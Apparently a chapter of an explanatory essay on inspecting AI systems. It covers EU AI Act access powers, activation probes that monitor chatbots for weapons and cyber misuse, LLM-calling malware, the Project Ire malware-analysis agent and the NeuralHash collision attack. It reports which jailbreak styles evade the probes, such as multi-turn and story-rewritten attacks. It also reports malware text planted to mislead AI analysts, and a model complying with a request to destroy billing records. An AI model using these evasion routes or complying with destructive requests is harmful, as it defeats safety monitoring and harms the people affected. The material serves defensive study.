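Both companies invite their auditors and can narrow or end their access. Neither company's terms give the public a way to check a redacted conclusion.

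### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulators in the European Union have some powers that don't depend on a developer's invitation. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for loans or jobs. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

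Article 14 doesn't require overseers to understand a system's internals. For example, a bank employee who knows that a lending model is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country can check those applications by hand without seeing the model's weights. The article's closest reference to interpretability is in its requirement about output, which gives available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account. These could include a tool that reads activations or a simple guide to what a score means.

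Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as lending and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 74 governs what national authorities may inspect. Providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. The authorities can demand source code only with a reasoned request, and only if two conditions hold:

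1. They need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
2. They have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or those have proved insufficient.

Inspectors can see the code only if they need it to check the high-risk requirements, so this power will have little use before those requirements apply. The code also may not give them what they need, because it doesn't show what a model has learned, as with Karpathy's name generator. Annex VII of the Act does cover weights. When an outside body has to certify a system before it goes on sale, that body may examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, again only as a last resort.

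Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, either to investigate risks that affect the whole EU or to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information it has requested isn't enough to tell. The Office can bring in independent experts, and can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, and can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the obligations for general-purpose models.

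Articles 74 and 92 give officials access but do not specify how they should use it. An expert the Commission appoints could try to work out a model's mechanisms. The expert could also search the model's training data, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and report the results without explaining the model's internals.

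## Defence against misuse in practice

An inspector appointed under the AI Act can take weeks to study a model, but a company that wants to stop people from planning cyberattacks with its chatbot has to judge each request while the chatbot is answering it. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that bypass this training. A second language model could read every conversation, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

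### How a probe works

The simplest probe passes a weighted sum through a function called a sigmoid:

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has only two activations, and training has produced $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=-2$. For a token with activations (3, 1), the sum is 4.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 3 and the score is 0.95. For a token with activations (0.5, −1), the sum is −1.75 and the score is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe flags only the first token.

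To train a probe, developers run labelled conversations through the model and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the harmful ones score high and the harmless ones low. The model doesn't change. The developers need access to its activations, but they don't need to know why harmful requests produce those activations, which nobody can yet explain in detail.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single token can score high by accident, so they trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. If one token scores 5 and the other 15 score −3, the average is −2.5 and the probe does not flag the text. They calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared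 with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion weights.

### Error rates and costs

Anthropic's probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system then combines the two verdicts:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score before the sigmoid. Cunningham and colleagues found that the combination worked better than either part because the two tended to make different mistakes. They ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of it on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous one.

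Paid testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The paper calls this the most robust system it tested, but the counts are small. At the previous system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, testers would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The savings in computation are much better established than the gain in security.

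Google DeepMind has also put probes into the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. It averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a hundred harmful tokens among several hundred thousand harmless ones barely change the average. The design they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which cut the misses to 3%.

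| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, built up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
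| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories by an AI | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The paper claims better performance than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost claim is right, but the selected probe beat only the smallest of the three Gemini models tested. The low overall error also hides many missed attacks, because a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting is sensible for a product in which nearly all requests are innocent. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave better results than using either alone, though the error bars are wide.

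Kramár and colleagues also had an AI system, AlphaEvolve, test about 2,500 probe designs. One of the designs it found performed about as well as their own. Late in the search, the code for the best designs began to include comments that the researchers found hard to understand, about things like "Holographic Attention". They could still use these designs because they could measure the errors on prompts that were not used in the search.

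In the newest result, from the company Reflection AI, researchers trained a probe with about 350,000 weights on a model with 501 billion (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it can assess a command using earlier messages. In one test, a user asked the model to destroy a company's billing records and described this as routine cleanup. The probe flagged both the request and the model's compliance, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, flagged neither.

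Across the whole test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the service's text generation by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The higher catch rate doesn't establish that activations are more informative than text, because the probe had trained on over a million passages labelled under the same policy, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt. Another language model had produced the labels by working through a flow chart of policy questions, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model. On single requests outside the probe's usual domain, language models raised fewer false alarms than the probe did.

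Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the model. When they counted only the attacks the probe missed, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, but a persistent attacker would. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

In all three systems, people use their judgement to write the policy, label the data and set the threshold. Deciding whether a request to scan a network is legitimate, for example, takes knowledge of security. A better understanding of the model might help people predict where a probe will fail, but Google's researchers found the weakness on long prompts through testing.

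### Malware that calls a language model

A probe works only if whoever runs the model also runs the probe. A company under attack usually has only a suspicious file, not the model or its activations. Some of these files are programs that contact a language model for instructions. This seems to make them harder to analyse, because the harmful commands may not exist until the program runs.

SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, based on a 2025 talk, points out that such malware still has to carry its prompts and some means of access to the model, usually a key issued by the provider. Keys from the big providers contain recognisable strings of characters. The researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious software, and found more than 7,000 that contained keys. Almost all were harmless programs whose developers had been careless.

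Searching for prompts worked better. The researchers extracted the prompts from the files, had a language model score them for malicious intent and read the highest-scoring ones themselves. They had already found MalTerminal by following the keys. It asks GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. It used a connection that OpenAI had retired by late 2023, so it may be the oldest known example of such malware. They found no sign that anyone had used it against a victim.

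In one respect this kind of malware is easier to read than ordinary malware, because its author has written its purpose in the prompt in English. An analyst can't tell from the prompt exactly which commands GPT-4 will return, but explaining GPT-4's weights would be a very indirect way to find out. The analyst can report the program's API key to the provider, and the program may stop working once the provider cancels it. Some authors prepare for this by including many keys. Versions of LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, contained 284 different keys.

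*Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN, a free tool from the security group Cisco Talos that looks for the same kinds of traces. It works from information already extracted from files, so nobody has to download or run the malware. Researchers used it to find CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks four commercial language models to vote on its next step. Unlike much ordinary malware, the program has no command server that defenders can find and block. But the models can only choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making sure the program survives a restart, so a defender who has read the menu can prepare for every action without predicting the votes.

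So far the threat is small. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), nobody has confirmed that CLOSEDQUORUM was used. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found that only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Most of the rest were demonstrations or security tests.

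### An AI agent with a decompiler

Searching for keys and prompts doesn't help with malware that contains neither. Analysts generally have to reverse-engineer such malware, and AI agents have begun to do so too. Most of the agents reviewed in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) rely on the conventional decompilers Ghidra or IDA Pro.

The best-known agent is Project Ire, which Microsoft announced in August 2025. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that a language model receives a file with no information about its origin. The model uses Ghidra and angr to map the program, then examines the important functions one at a time and records its findings. A second tool checks the final report against this record. In one case the agent mistook a function for a defence against analysts, and the checker marked the claim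 as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules.

Microsoft reports two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{malware flagged}}{\text{all files flagged}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{malware flagged}}{\text{all malware}}$$

On a public collection of Windows drivers, the agent's precision was 0.98 and its recall 0.83. A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. On these, precision was 0.89 but recall was only 0.26, and the agent flagged 4% of the harmless files. These figures imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious, and that the agent caught about 570 of them, missed over 1,600 and raised about 70 false alarms.

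That would still spare the experts from reviewing hundreds of files. But precision depends on the share of files that are malicious. If only one file in a hundred had been malicious, the same agent would have caught about 10 malicious files and raised nearly 160 false alarms, for a precision of 6%. In August 2026, Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, still gave only the driver figures and said that the agent "will ship" inside the company's Defender software.

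The agent's record of evidence lets a person check a verdict without repeating the whole analysis. Checking can reveal human mistakes as well as the agent's. Mike Walker of Microsoft says in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent has several times contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. Malware authors have also started to include text meant to mislead AI analysts, and Markovic reports that one such text spread to unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use. A record helps here because a claim tied to a particular function is harder to fake than a general impression of the file.

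Decompilers trained on malware may give such agents better material. *LLM4CodeRE* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of its model's output on one set of programs compiled and ran, against 48% for LLM4Decompile. But as with other language-model decompilers, code that runs may still behave differently from the original. Much malware is also deliberately scrambled. None of the papers reviewed in *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* deals mainly with unscrambling code, though nearly a third deal mainly with detecting or classifying malware. The same review reports that practical work still depends heavily on human experts.

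### Apple's NeuralHash

People sometimes want to examine a system that is meant to watch them. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The system used NeuralHash, a neural network that gives each photo a short fingerprint. Apple published a description of the system but not the network.

Within two weeks, a pseudonymous Reddit user reported that the network was already present in released versions of the iPhone's software, under disguised names. The user converted it to a standard format and published a script that reproduced the whole calculation. The network reduces a photo to 128 numbers, which the software multiplies by a fixed table to get 96 more. It keeps only their signs:

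$$b_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r_i\cdot v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the list of 128 numbers, $r_i$ is row $i$ of the table, and $b_i$ is one of the fingerprint's 96 bits. Resizing a photo changes $v$ slightly but flips few of the signs, so the fingerprint usually survives. The drawback is that two unrelated pictures can have the same fingerprint.

Critics could now demonstrate this. Within hours, Cory Cornelius of Intel Labs published an artificial image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Brad Dwyer of Roboflow then ran the network on 1.43 million images from a public collection and found two pairs of different pictures whose fingerprints matched by accident. Neither explained what the network's weights did. Both needed a working copy of the network, and Cornelius also needed its gradients to make his image.

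Accidental matches alone were unlikely to get an account flagged. Apple planned to act only after about 30 matches in one account, and it assumed one false match per million photos. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have an average of 0.1 false matches. But the calculation covers only accidents, and Cornelius's image showed that people could make false matches on purpose. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one. It also pointed to further safeguards, including a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers and human reviewers.

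Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The extraction may have contributed, but it was probably not the main reason. Many critics' greatest fear was that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of images, an objection they based on the published description. Examining the extracted network could not confirm or refute that objection, because the phones would have held the list of images to search for only in encrypted form. When Apple explained its decision in 2023, it cited the risks of mass surveillance and of new vulnerabilities that data thieves could exploit.

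### The law on taking software apart

US courts have often held that copying a program to study it is fair use. In 2023 a federal appeals court largely sided with Corellium, a company that sells virtual iPhones to security researchers, against Apple's copyright claim. Under federal trade secret law, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. But a licence can forbid it, and courts have enforced such terms.

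A separate rule, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The current exemptions, from October 2024, cover good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. Someone who breaks a lock to look for racial bias may not qualify, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harms, but the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office had concluded that the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't stop a company from suing.

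European Union law protects observing a program more firmly than decompiling it. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take that right away. Decompiling without permission is lawful mainly to make other software work with the program. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any conditions in the contract. Decompiling a photo scanner to check whether it produces false matches doesn't clearly fall under either purpose.

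The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. But it doesn't override copyright, and it remains unsettled whether a network's weights count as a computer program under the Software Directive. A European who repeated the NeuralHash extraction today could therefore be clearly allowed to run the network, while the legality of copying it out of the phone would be uncertain.
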